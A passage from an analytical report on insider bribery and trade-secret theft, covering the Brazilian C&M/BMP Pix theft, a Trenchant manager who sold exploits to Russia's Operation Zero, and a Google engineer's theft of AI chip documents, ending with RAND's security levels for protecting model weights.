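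Two cryptocurrency platforms, SmartPay and Truther, seem to have noticed the theft before BMP or C&M did. They detected unusual purchases at 12.18 am, nearly two hours before BMP's first loss, so the thieves may have started with another institution. Rodolfo Almeida of the security company ViperX told Correio Braziliense that nobody had been monitoring the transfers and that a cryptocurrency broker had raised the alarm.

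Folha do Progresso's *Ataque hacker desvia R$ 710 milhões de instituições financeiras através do Pix* reports that police traced the access to Roque. They arrested him on 3 July, less than four months after he sold his login. Abouammo stayed free for almost five years after his first lookup at Twitter, but a bank will soon notice that hundreds of millions of reais are missing.

### What the theft cost

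Estimates of the loss vary more than sevenfold, partly because they count different victims.

| Loss in reais | What it counts | Damage ratio, if the bribes were 15,000 reais |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | BMP's public figure | 27,000 |
| 541 million | BMP's loss as reported to police | 36,000 |
| 694 million | BMP and two unnamed institutions that went to the police | 46,000 |
| 800 million | Preliminary central bank estimate for eight institutions, as reported in the press | 53,000 |
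| 1 billion | Upper end of an early press estimate for six institutions | 67,000 |
| 3 billion | A much higher estimate, without a breakdown by victim | 200,000 |

Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Ataque billonario al sistema financiero brasileño* (2025), the Spanish edition of its report, gives the figures of 400 million and 800 million. Correio Braziliense's *Hacker desviou até R$ 1 bi* (2025) gives the estimate of up to 1 billion. The number of victims is also uncertain. BMP told Reuters that it was one of six affected institutions, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (2025), while the central bank did not name any.

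The best-supported figure is 541 million, because investigators linked it to 166 specific transfers. BMP recovered 160 million in the first few days, so its lower figure may be roughly the 381 million still missing. BMP's own statements warrant some caution, because federal police have since accused seven of its executives and partners of offences including money laundering and withholding information from the central bank, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *PF indicia sete da cúpula do BMP por gestão fraudulenta*. That inquiry grew out of an investigation into large cash deposits, not the theft.

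The total loss was probably at least 694 million, since other victims may not have gone to the police. The estimate of 800 million is plausible, but the estimate of 3 billion is hard to trust without a list of victims.

Counting only BMP's loss, the damage ratio is almost 60 times that of the Coinbase case, which was about 620. The thieves could send millions of reais at once through C&M's systems, without having to persuade customers one at a time as the Coinbase thieves did.

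The thieves' profit was much smaller than the banks' loss. Apura cited a report that they had converted $30 million to $40 million (roughly 160 million to 220 million reais) into cryptocurrency. That is still about 11,000 to 15,000 times what Roque received, but the thieves probably also had to pay account holders and money launderers.

Roque's salary is not public, so it is unclear exactly how many months' pay the bribe was worth. The 15,000 reais equalled just under ten months of Brazil's minimum wage, which was 1,518 reais a month. Roque probably earned more than that, and if he earned three times the minimum wage, the bribe was worth a little over three months' pay.

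### What Roque thought he was selling

Roque's price was close to the $2,500 that buyers reportedly offered individual support agents in India, even though the access he sold was very different. This is consistent with the acceptance condition, which does not depend on the buyer's gain. Roque may also have misjudged his own risk because he did not know what the buyers planned.

He almost certainly knew that he was helping criminals. C&M said the recruiter introduced himself as "connected to hackers". The payment for Roque's password also came in cash, by courier. Roque knew that his employer connected banks to the payment system, so he had good reason to suspect that the target was money. The police had no doubt that he was a co-author of the crime.

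It is much less clear that he knew the scale of the theft. Published accounts of his confession do not include his explanation of what he thought the access was for. A technician who has never handled reserve accounts might imagine the theft of some data, or of a few thousand reais from a few customers, without realising that his login offered a route to the reserves of several institutions.

This kind of ignorance lowers an insider's price in two ways. First, the insider does not know how much to ask for. One per cent of BMP's loss was 5.4 million reais, about 360 times what Roque received. Even by the lower estimate, the thieves converted enough into cryptocurrency to pay him that much.

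Ignorance also makes the likely punishment seem smaller. Someone who sells a password and expects a minor fraud may think mainly about losing the job. The same person would demand far more money, or refuse, if told that the login would start what police called the largest theft of its kind in Brazil's history and that investigators would look for whoever had provided access. The buyers knew the scale of the planned theft and Roque may not have, so they had good reason to tell him as little as possible.

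Splitting the work into two stages probably also helped the group. Roque could hand over his password in a moment and pass it off as carelessness. Entering commands was harder to excuse, but by the time the group asked him to do that, he had already taken its money and could not easily report the group without exposing himself.

His login was also worth little without the buyers' knowledge of the payment system, the accounts they had ready to receive the money, and their means of turning it into cryptocurrency. One company that received more than $8 million had opened only on 11 June. Roque could not have carried out the theft alone, and few other buyers could have used his login.

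Apura found 32 leaked C&M credentials, including what appeared to be administrator passwords. If any still worked, the group had an alternative to bribing the technician, but the bribe suggests that the leaked credentials were not enough.

The 15,000 reais may not have been the whole price. Roque told police that on the day of the theft the group said it would let the dust settle and then talk to him about "other sums", without naming a figure. He never heard from it again. No earlier promise of more money has been reported, though one would help explain why he accepted so little in advance.

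### C&M's explanation

C&M first blamed a breach at one of its clients and the misuse of that client's credentials, and said there had been no direct intrusion into its own systems. After the police identified Roque, it acknowledged that the incident had begun with an employee's credentials, but still said that nobody had exploited a technical flaw and that its systems had no known vulnerability.

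This may be true in the narrow sense that the software worked as designed. The thieves used valid credentials, and the central bank received correctly signed orders. But the design let someone with a junior technician's login reach the signing keys of several financial institutions. If C&M had applied least privilege strictly, or required someone at the client bank to approve unusually large transfers, Roque's login would have been worth much less.

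C&M also said that outsiders had used "social engineering" on Roque, a term that usually means tricking someone into giving up access. The term would fit if the group misled him about its plans, but it makes him sound more like a victim than the police account does. He took money twice, about two months apart, and had time to tell his employer.

### Recovery, arrests and new rules

In mid-July 2025 federal police and São Paulo prosecutors arrested two people suspected of laundering the proceeds. At one address they found the private key to a wallet holding cryptocurrency worth 5.5 million reais, which they transferred to the prosecutors' custody. A court froze another 32 million. Together with the 160 million that BMP recovered, this comes to almost 200 million reais, about a quarter of the central bank's preliminary estimate of the loss.

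The police said Roque would answer for at least criminal association and aggravated theft involving fraud and abuse of trust. It is unclear whether a court has tried him, or whether investigators have identified the person from the bar or the four voices on the phone.

The central bank disconnected C&M on the day of the theft and partly restored its service on 3 July, at first allowing Pix transfers only on weekdays between 6.30 am and 6.30 pm. The interruption also affected institutions that had lost no money in the theft, and the damage ratio does not include this disruption. The central bank also suspended seven institutions from Pix on suspicion that they had received stolen money.

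After Roque's case, thieves again used credentials to take 710 million reais through another provider, Sinqia, Folha do Progresso reported. In September 2025 the central bank issued rules on how providers obtain accreditation, and it tightened them in January 2026. Until a provider is accredited, the institutions that connect through it can send no more than 15,000 reais per transaction, according to O Povo's *BC aperta regras de provedores de TI para instituições financeiras* (2026).

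Under the limit, the thieves would have needed about 36,000 transfers instead of 166 to take BMP's 541 million reais, or two every second for five hours. Software could do that, but the volume would be much easier to spot and the receiving accounts harder to manage. The limit ends once the provider is accredited, and protection then depends on the provider's own controls.

C&M has since decided to stop connecting banks. In July 2026 C&M Software (2026) said it had voluntarily asked to give up its accreditation and that no regulatory obstacle had forced it to. It also said the new rules brought responsibilities far from its main work of developing software, so they seem to have influenced the decision.

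In December 2026 the central bank liquidated institutions belonging to the BMP group, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC liquida instituições de grupo que prestava serviços a Casas Bahia* (2026). The liquidations should be counted among the losses from Roque's bribe only if there is evidence that the theft caused them. BMP had said in July 2025 that it had enough collateral to cover everything the thieves took.

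## A defence contractor's manager who sold software exploits to a Russian broker

Peter Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024 at Trenchant, a company that builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he stole eight of the company's products and sold them to a Russian broker called Operation Zero, which promised him more than $4 million and paid about $1.3 million. Nobody recruited Williams, and he knew the value of what he was selling, whereas Roque, the Brazilian technician, may not have understood what his login was worth.

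The manager pleaded guilty in October 2025, so the basic facts rest on his own admissions. The journalist Kim Zetter has reported most of the detail from court papers. The evidence is weakest on the harm, because prosecutors have never said what the eight tools do and the court sealed the statements describing the damage.

### What an exploit is and why governments buy them

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to get into a device or take control of it, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix. Intelligence agencies and police buy exploits because modern phones encrypt their contents, and breaking into the phone is often the only way to read them.

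In 2016 the FBI used a tool from the Australian company Azimuth Security to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. L3Harris, an American defence contractor, bought Azimuth and another Australian company, Linchpin Labs, in 2018 and merged them into Trenchant. Williams had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and had reportedly been at Linchpin since 2016.

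Copying an exploit leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner is still harmed, because each new user makes it more likely that the software's maker will discover and fix the flaw, and the exploit may then stop working for everyone. Buyers face the same risk, and they often withhold part of the price until they know that the exploit works and keeps working.

### A seller who volunteered

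Williams approached Operation Zero, according to the statement of facts filed with his guilty plea, as reported in Zetter (2025), *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*. In April 2022 he opened an email account under the name John Taylor and contacted the broker. Prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest prices on the open market. The Justice Department's press releases don't make clear who approached whom.

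Operation Zero advertised what it would pay for exploits and waited for sellers, which avoided the work and risk of approaching insiders. Trenchant's staff therefore had no approach to report, and training them to recognise one would not have helped.

A broker's public price list reaches everyone who has something to sell, but the people who respond are those already willing to sell for the advertised price. The price paid to a volunteer is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to recruit a colleague. Other developers at Trenchant presumably knew that such brokers existed, and there is no evidence that any of them sold anything.

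An insider who volunteers takes on some of the buyer's risk, because he has to find a customer without contacting the police by mistake. Williams signed every contract as John Taylor and stripped the code of anything that pointed to him or Trenchant. It is unclear whether Operation Zero learned who he was. It may have taken him for an independent researcher selling his own discoveries, since such researchers are a common source of exploits. A buyer who does not know the insider's name has little to blackmail him with, so Williams was probably freer to stop than Abouammo or Roque.

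At some point he recognised that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He still sold the Russians at least one more tool after that.

### What he was paid, and what he already earned

Williams negotiated a separate contract for each tool. Each combined an initial payment with periodic payments for follow-on support, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month, which could mean adapting the exploit after the software's maker issued a fix.

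Citing court papers, Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the manager earned more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, including the $775,000 in 2024.

| Sum | What it represents | Months of his 2024 pay |
|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | First contract, April 2022 | 4 |
| $500,000 | Last contract, June 2025 | 8 |
| $1.3 million | Total received | 20 |
| $2 million | Largest known contract, December 2023 | 31 |
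| $4 million | Approximate total promised | 62 |

He earned less in earlier years, so the first contract was worth about five months of his average pay over the period. Relative to income, he cost no more than the Coinbase support agents in India, although his first sale brought in almost 100 times the highest offer reported there.

The Williams case is good evidence that high pay alone does not protect a company. It is weaker evidence that executives are as easy to corrupt as support agents, because Williams is only one person, he volunteered, and he probably expected more contracts after the first.

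The acceptance condition suggests he thought he was very unlikely to be caught. Suppose he stood to lose ten years of his 2024 pay, or $7.75 million, leaving aside the risk of prison. Even if he had no scruples, it would have made sense to accept $240,000 only if he thought the chance of detection was about 3 per cent or less. For the full $4 million, he could have tolerated a chance of about 50 per cent.

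Operation Zero seems to have based its prices on the market for exploits rather than on Williams's circumstances. In September 2023 it announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. Just over two months later it agreed to pay him $2 million for one tool, a sum that prosecutors described as consistent with its public offer. Williams could look up the going rate and ask for it, which an insider selling a password cannot do, and this helps explain why he was promised so much more than Roque.

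But he received only about a third of what he was promised. If Operation Zero paid the first contract in full and the $300,000 due at the start of the last one, about $760,000 is left for the other six tools, so it can't have paid much more than 38 per cent of the $2 million contract. Some of the unpaid money may have depended on support he never provided or on exploits that stopped working. Operation Zero may also have withheld some because he could not sue for payment for stolen tools. The FBI obtained copies of the contracts.

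### A broker between the insider and the state

Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company owned by Sergey Zelenyuk. It has said it will sell only to customers from non-NATO countries and has tried to sell to foreign intelligence agencies, according to a US Treasury statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026). It has offered up to $4 million for exploits targeting the messaging service Telegram. When Williams pleaded guilty, American prosecutors noted that the broker publicly advertised the Russian government as a customer (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*).

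None of this proves that the Russian state received Williams's tools. The Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold them to "at least one unauthorized user", but did not name the user. No published evidence shows that the state owns the company or directed these purchases. Still, Russian agencies were probably at least offered the tools, because the broker advertised them as customers and they had an obvious interest in American exploits.

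Selling to Operation Zero, a business with contracts and published prices, may have troubled Williams's conscience less than dealing with a Russian intelligence officer. His lawyer later told the court that the broker also had commercial customers and that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew or intended that it would resell to any government. The lawyer argued that prosecutors would have brought more serious charges if they had believed otherwise. They charged Williams only with theft of trade secrets, whereas Abouammo, who dealt with a prince's aide, was convicted of acting as a foreign agent.

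A state that buys through a broker avoids the cost and embarrassment of failed recruitment, but the broker can sell the same tools to others. Trenchant learned of the theft in October 2024, two and a half years after Williams's first sale, because one of its tools had turned up with a foreign broker. A state that had recruited him directly and kept the tools to itself might have left no such trace.

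On 24 February 2026, the day of Williams's sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies. One of them, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that the sanctions were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law aimed at foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets.

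The sanctions freeze any property in the United States and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with those named. This will probably have little effect on a Russian company that pays in cryptocurrency and avoids NATO customers. Zelenyuk had also set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, which the US authorities believe helped him get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks. The new sanctions may affect sellers more, because an American researcher who sells Operation Zero an exploit now risks breaking the law even if the exploit is entirely the researcher's own work.

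### The manager who oversaw the inquiry

Williams had very broad access to Trenchant's secure network, which held its hacking tools and was cut off from the internet. He could also see the records of what other people did there. His access let him choose what to steal and gave him a good idea of what the company's monitoring would miss. Under the principle of least privilege, Trenchant would have had to ask whether a manager needed this much access for his daily work.

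Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager in October 2024, the same month it learned that its code had leaked. It opened an internal inquiry and gave him oversight of the investigator. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected a device to the internet.

In February 2025 Trenchant called a developer to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. Williams told him by video call that he was suspected of working for another company and suspended him, and the company later dismissed him. The developer told the news site TechCrunch that colleagues said he was suspected of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome tools.

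Prosecutors accused Williams of standing idly by while a subordinate took the blame. It is not established whether he also steered suspicion towards the developer. Zetter raised the possibility in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, but noted that the court documents didn't address it. Williams had good reason to welcome the developer's dismissal, since companies usually stop looking once they believe they have found the thief.

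An insider normally has to guess p in the acceptance condition. Williams could observe and partly control it because he would hear what the company's investigator had found. The FBI's separate investigation was harder to influence, although he tried to appear helpful. He met agents voluntarily on 2 July 2025 and described the most likely way for an insider to take code without setting off an alarm. He later admitted using this method.

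He had sent Operation Zero the eighth tool only days before that meeting. The Justice Department says he kept dealing with the broker after the interview. This probably refers to payments, since he moved the first $300,000 into his bank account in August and was waiting for the rest. After seven thefts, he was in much the same position as a phone company worker who has already sold several SIM swaps, which may explain why he persisted despite the apparent risk.

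On 6 August he met the agents again at Trenchant's Washington office, and they asked what he knew about Operation Zero. He pretended to know nothing useful. After about an hour they showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments and copies of his contracts, and he confessed. Trenchant dismissed him the same day.

### The defence's account

Williams told the court he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020. His wife described a growing workload and signs of burnout, and said he had refused to step back because he felt obliged to the people who depended on him. His brother wrote that he had chronic back pain and was under financial pressure as the family's only earner. Williams accepted that his condition had not caused the crimes, but said it explained his poor judgement.

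His lawyer also argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified government property, and that Williams had sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm". The second claim is hard to accept, because a broker has little reason to promise $2 million for a harmless exploit, and Williams kept selling after he knew his code was spreading.

Prosecutors replied that any money troubles came from his taste for luxury. He spent more than $715,000 on holidays, bought a Tesla and a Porsche, and put $300,000 towards a house in Washington that cost about $1.5 million. His lawyer said the spending was meant to make up for time away from his family. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists 22 watches for forfeiture, seven of them replicas.

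The two accounts are compatible. A man earning $775,000 a year can feel short of money if he has committed to spending more than that, so an employer who looks only at salaries may miss him. Debts and unexplained spending are better warning signs, but Williams's salary was high enough that expensive cars and holidays would not have stood out.

### The sentence and the disputed loss

Prosecutors asked for nine years in prison. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with the house and other property.

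The U.S. Department of Justice says Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million. The figure began as an estimate he gave the FBI, and it covered only two of the eight tools. It may represent revenue Trenchant could have earned from them. His lawyer complained that the government had provided a summary of the company's losses only the day before sentencing, leaving little time to challenge it.

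The court later ordered Williams to pay $11.3 million in restitution, about a third of what prosecutors wanted, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. That is still almost nine times what he received. The stricter version of the acceptance condition assumes that an insider who is caught forfeits only the bribe, so it understates the penalty here, at least if he can pay.

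The damage ratio is about 27 using the $35 million estimate and about 9 using the restitution figure. Both are far below the ratios of about 200 at AT&T and 620 at Coinbase, partly because the broker paid Williams something closer to a market price. Neither figure includes the harm to the agencies that relied on the tools, or to anyone whose phone or computer a later buyer broke into.

*L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Russian government hackers and Chinese criminals had used Coruna, an iPhone-hacking toolkit that L3Harris had probably designed. Two former employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of it. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relayed speculation that a Trenchant employee had sold the toolkit to the Russian government. The timing and the buyers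 fit Williams's sales, but prosecutors have not said whether any of the eight tools he sold was part of Coruna.

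## AI companies as targets: the Google chip secrets case and what laboratories guard against

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, while he was dealing with start-ups in China. Williams, the Trenchant manager, had a contract and a price for each tool he stole, but Ding had neither, and no published evidence shows that anyone paid him. He wanted a bigger career than he had at Google and thought he could have it in China.

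A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. That makes the case a poor example of state recruitment, although it is often described as one.

### What Ding took

Google trains its AI models in data centres that link thousands of specialised chips. It buys some of these chips, called GPUs, from another company and designs others, called TPUs, itself. Software divides the work of training a single model among the chips. Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on this software, and the company let him read confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that manage them.

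The trade secrets that prosecutors listed all concerned this machinery. None was a set of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. A thief with the weights has something close to a finished product and mainly needs computers to run it, whereas one with Google's chip designs would still have to get the chips made, write or adapt the software and train a model.

Published counts of the files differ because they measure different things. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), then more than 1,000 in a new indictment in February 2025. By the trial, the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, but prosecutors claimed that only 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. The count of 105 is the better measure of what Google lost, since the other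 documents may have been confidential but of little value to a competitor.

### From a recruiter to a chief technology officer's post

Ding was born in China, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for two chip-industry companies before joining Google. In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China called Julian Li, according to The Wire China's report on the trial. He sent Li his CV in May 2021. Li put him in touch with six Chinese companies, without much success. One thought he had too little experience of GPU research, and another doubted that an engineer used to Google's in-house systems would adapt well elsewhere.

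In April 2022 Li introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company that needed a chief technology officer. The two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files to his personal account, and by the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600.

Yuan made Ding a written offer in June. According to the indictment published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the offer included 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), an annual bonus and company stock. Ding accepted and did not tell Google.

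The job was probably not a reward for files Ding had already agreed to bring, because the uploads began about three weeks before the emails setting out the offer. Yuan could have asked for the files during the call in May, but prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. More likely, Ding expected to leave Google soon and wanted the material for whatever he did next. His lawyers gave the jury a similar but more innocent explanation, that he had always taken copious notes and copied these files to remember his own work.

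One exchange comes closer to an outsider asking an insider for secrets. In August 2022 Yuan sent Ding a message about Google's internal document library and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. Many departing engineers would draw that distinction, but Ding was still at Google and already had hundreds of the documents in his own account.

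### His own company

Ding spent almost five months in China between October 2022 and March 2023 while still employed by Google. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and he and Yuan planned to build a supercomputer that could train a similar model. They hoped to raise $5 million to $8 million. When prosecutors first charged Ding, they said potential investors had heard that he was Rongshu's chief technology officer and owned 20 per cent of its stock.

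Three well-known investment firms declined the pitch. One said it did not cover many technical points and explained too little about how the system would work. Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023, at about the time the main series of uploads ended.

By the end of May Ding had started his own venture, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that gives start-ups money and advice in return for shares. Prosecutors alleged that his application included a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own. He also named as a referee a Google vice-president whom he had never met or asked for a reference. According to prosecutors, Ding had set up the email account he listed for the vice-president in order to impersonate him. MiraclePlus accepted Ding. In November he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing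 systems on this scale. In his slides he also proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

Ding was therefore both the insider and, in a sense, the buyer, because he took the documents from Google for the benefit of a company he controlled. Yuan and MiraclePlus each offered him something valuable, but they wanted a founder or an executive with experience at Google, and he could have offered that without copying any files.

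### What the career was worth

Ding's salary at Rongshu was about $178,000 a year before the bonus and stock. An experienced engineer at Google may well earn more than that with shares included, so short-term pay was probably not the attraction. Ding was a mid-level engineer at Google, and Rongshu offered to put him in charge of its technology and give him part of the company.

His own company, Zhisuan, offered more. MiraclePlus normally invests $300,000 for 7 per cent of a start-up, which values the start-up at about $4.3 million. If Ding had owned the other 93 per cent of Zhisuan, his share would have been worth about $4 million on paper, far more than the $300,000 threshold of the hypothetical engineer in the first section. But he could not have spent that paper value, and Zhisuan no longer operates.

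The US State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake, and the indictment describes an agreement that Ding signed on 20 November 2023. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reported that MiraclePlus denied having invested. The indictment and the denial may both be accurate if Ding signed the agreement but the money never followed. Google suspended him less than six weeks after the signing.

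The acceptance condition describes a bribe better than a career move. Someone who takes $300,000 for a password knows he is being paid to betray his employer, but accepting a senior job in another country is not wrong in itself, and an engineer who does so can tell himself that the documents he takes are only notes. Ding told FBI agents that he had taken the notes "only for my career", in an interview that the judge later kept from the jury. If he believed it, his moral reluctance (m in the condition) was very low, and no buyer had to overcome it.

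Employers also find it hard to tell when a career opportunity is being offered in return for privileged access. Coinbase's outsourced agents had no legitimate reason to receive money from strangers, but engineers at AI companies hear from recruiters all the time, most of whom only want to hire them. Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer who later worked for the Saudi prince's foundation, also seems to have wanted a job more than cash. But prosecutors alleged that a prince's aide was asking for information about particular people in his case, while Ding seems to have decided for himself what to copy.

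### Whether the Chinese state paid or directed him

The published evidence does not show that any Chinese state body paid Ding or told him what to take. His lawyers argued before the trial that the espionage charges should fail for this reason. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the economic espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors need to prove only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Abouammo's foreign-agent conviction, by contrast, depended on his agreement to act under Saudi direction.

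Prosecutors had evidence that Ding hoped to work with the state. In November 2023 he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would put 10 million yuan into Zhisuan if MiraclePlus took part. He listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among his prospective customers. His presentations cited national policies favouring AI.

Around December 2023, more than seven months after the main uploads ended, Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes encourage people doing research abroad to bring their knowledge to China in exchange for salaries, research funds or laboratory space, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025). Ding wrote that he would help China reach an international standard of computing infrastructure. A talent programme resembles Operation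 Zero's public price list in that the state can advertise and wait for volunteers. But it also attracts people who have stolen nothing, so an application is only weak evidence of espionage.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* (2026), an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

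The dates were the reason it did not last. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his dealings with state bodies began in September 2023. *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* (Courthouse News, 2026) reports that Chhabria said at a hearing it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intention when he took the secrets from what he did later. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022.

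Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking state-owned customers. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. One of Ding's lawyers said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

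The acquittal therefore leaves open what Ding intended by the end of 2023. He may well have been willing to help the government by then, if only because it was a promising customer. But there is much better evidence that Ding, an ambitious engineer, sought state support than that the state recruited him.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He called the conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, partly because Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son. Ding must also pay just over $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI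 trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

Williams received 87 months for taking eight products. Several differences between the cases may explain the gap. Williams sold what he stole to a broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer, while nobody showed that Ding gave his files to anyone. A defence expert also testified that rebuilding Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents was "very implausible". The restitution does not show what the files would be worth to a competitor, and a damage ratio cannot be calculated because no payment for them is known.

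Prison was probably a small part of the consequences for Ding. His lawyers said that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States, where he had been a permanent resident since 2021. They had an interest in making his situation sound bleak, but both predictions are plausible. An engineer weighing a similar choice would have reason to fear losing a well-paid career more than a year in prison, though someone already planning to move to China for good would fear that loss much less.

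The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, apparently under the same law used against Operation Zero. Rongshu, which had offered Ding a job while he was copying files, was not sanctioned. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. Zhisuan was already defunct, so the sanctions matter mainly to MiraclePlus and to other investors, who now have a reason to ask whether a founder from an American AI company has brought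 stolen trade secrets.

### How Google missed it

Google had more protection than most of the companies in the earlier cases. Prosecutors, who had to prove that it took reasonable care of its secrets, described guards, cameras, restricted floors and two-step logins. Google limited the most sensitive documents to people whose work related to them, logged file transfers, and restricted network access for staff travelling to China. It also compared badge records with login locations to alert its security team when someone seemed to be in two places at once.

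None of these safeguards exposed Ding during the year in which he took the 1,255 documents. Least privilege could do little, because he needed many of them for his work. Monitoring could have done more, but Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day, and Ding's uploads were roughly one in every 1.7 million over the year. Google's investigators testified that the way he copied the documents also made them harder for the software to recognise.

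In early December 2023 the software did flag 66 more files that Ding had uploaded. Some contained information about Google employees, and the company suspected that he might be leaving and hoping to take colleagues with him. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, when it was one in the morning in Beijing, where Ding was raising money. The investigator remembered that the room was dark and that Ding was dishevelled and did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's documents, and the investigator closed the case.

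Google could have checked that story. An intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office the same week that Ding's laptop was connecting from China. The location system was supposed to catch such contradictions, but Google did not act on this one. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office. If so, the badge records already contained many false entries, which would have made Ding's less noticeable.

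The day after Ding's November presentation, MiraclePlus also published a profile of him in which it boasted of the platform he had built at Google. Google learned of the presentation around 29 December from someone outside the company, who has not been publicly identified. It then suspended his access, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. Twitter's logs had also become useful only after an outsider warned the company whom to look for.

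Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. FBI agents searched his house on the 6th. If the tip had come ten days later, he would probably have been in China and, like Alzabarah, out of reach of American prosecutors.

### What AI developers say about bought insiders

Model weights would be more valuable to steal than Google's chip documents, and they are attractive to thieves because they are small relative to their cost. In May 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which has since given companies a common vocabulary for the problem. It sorts attackers into five categories and matches each with a security level at which a system can probably stop them.

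| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

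The RAND report treats bribery, extortion and planted job candidates as ways to obtain the weights, alongside technical attacks. Its recommendations include storing the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up programmes to detect dishonest insiders.

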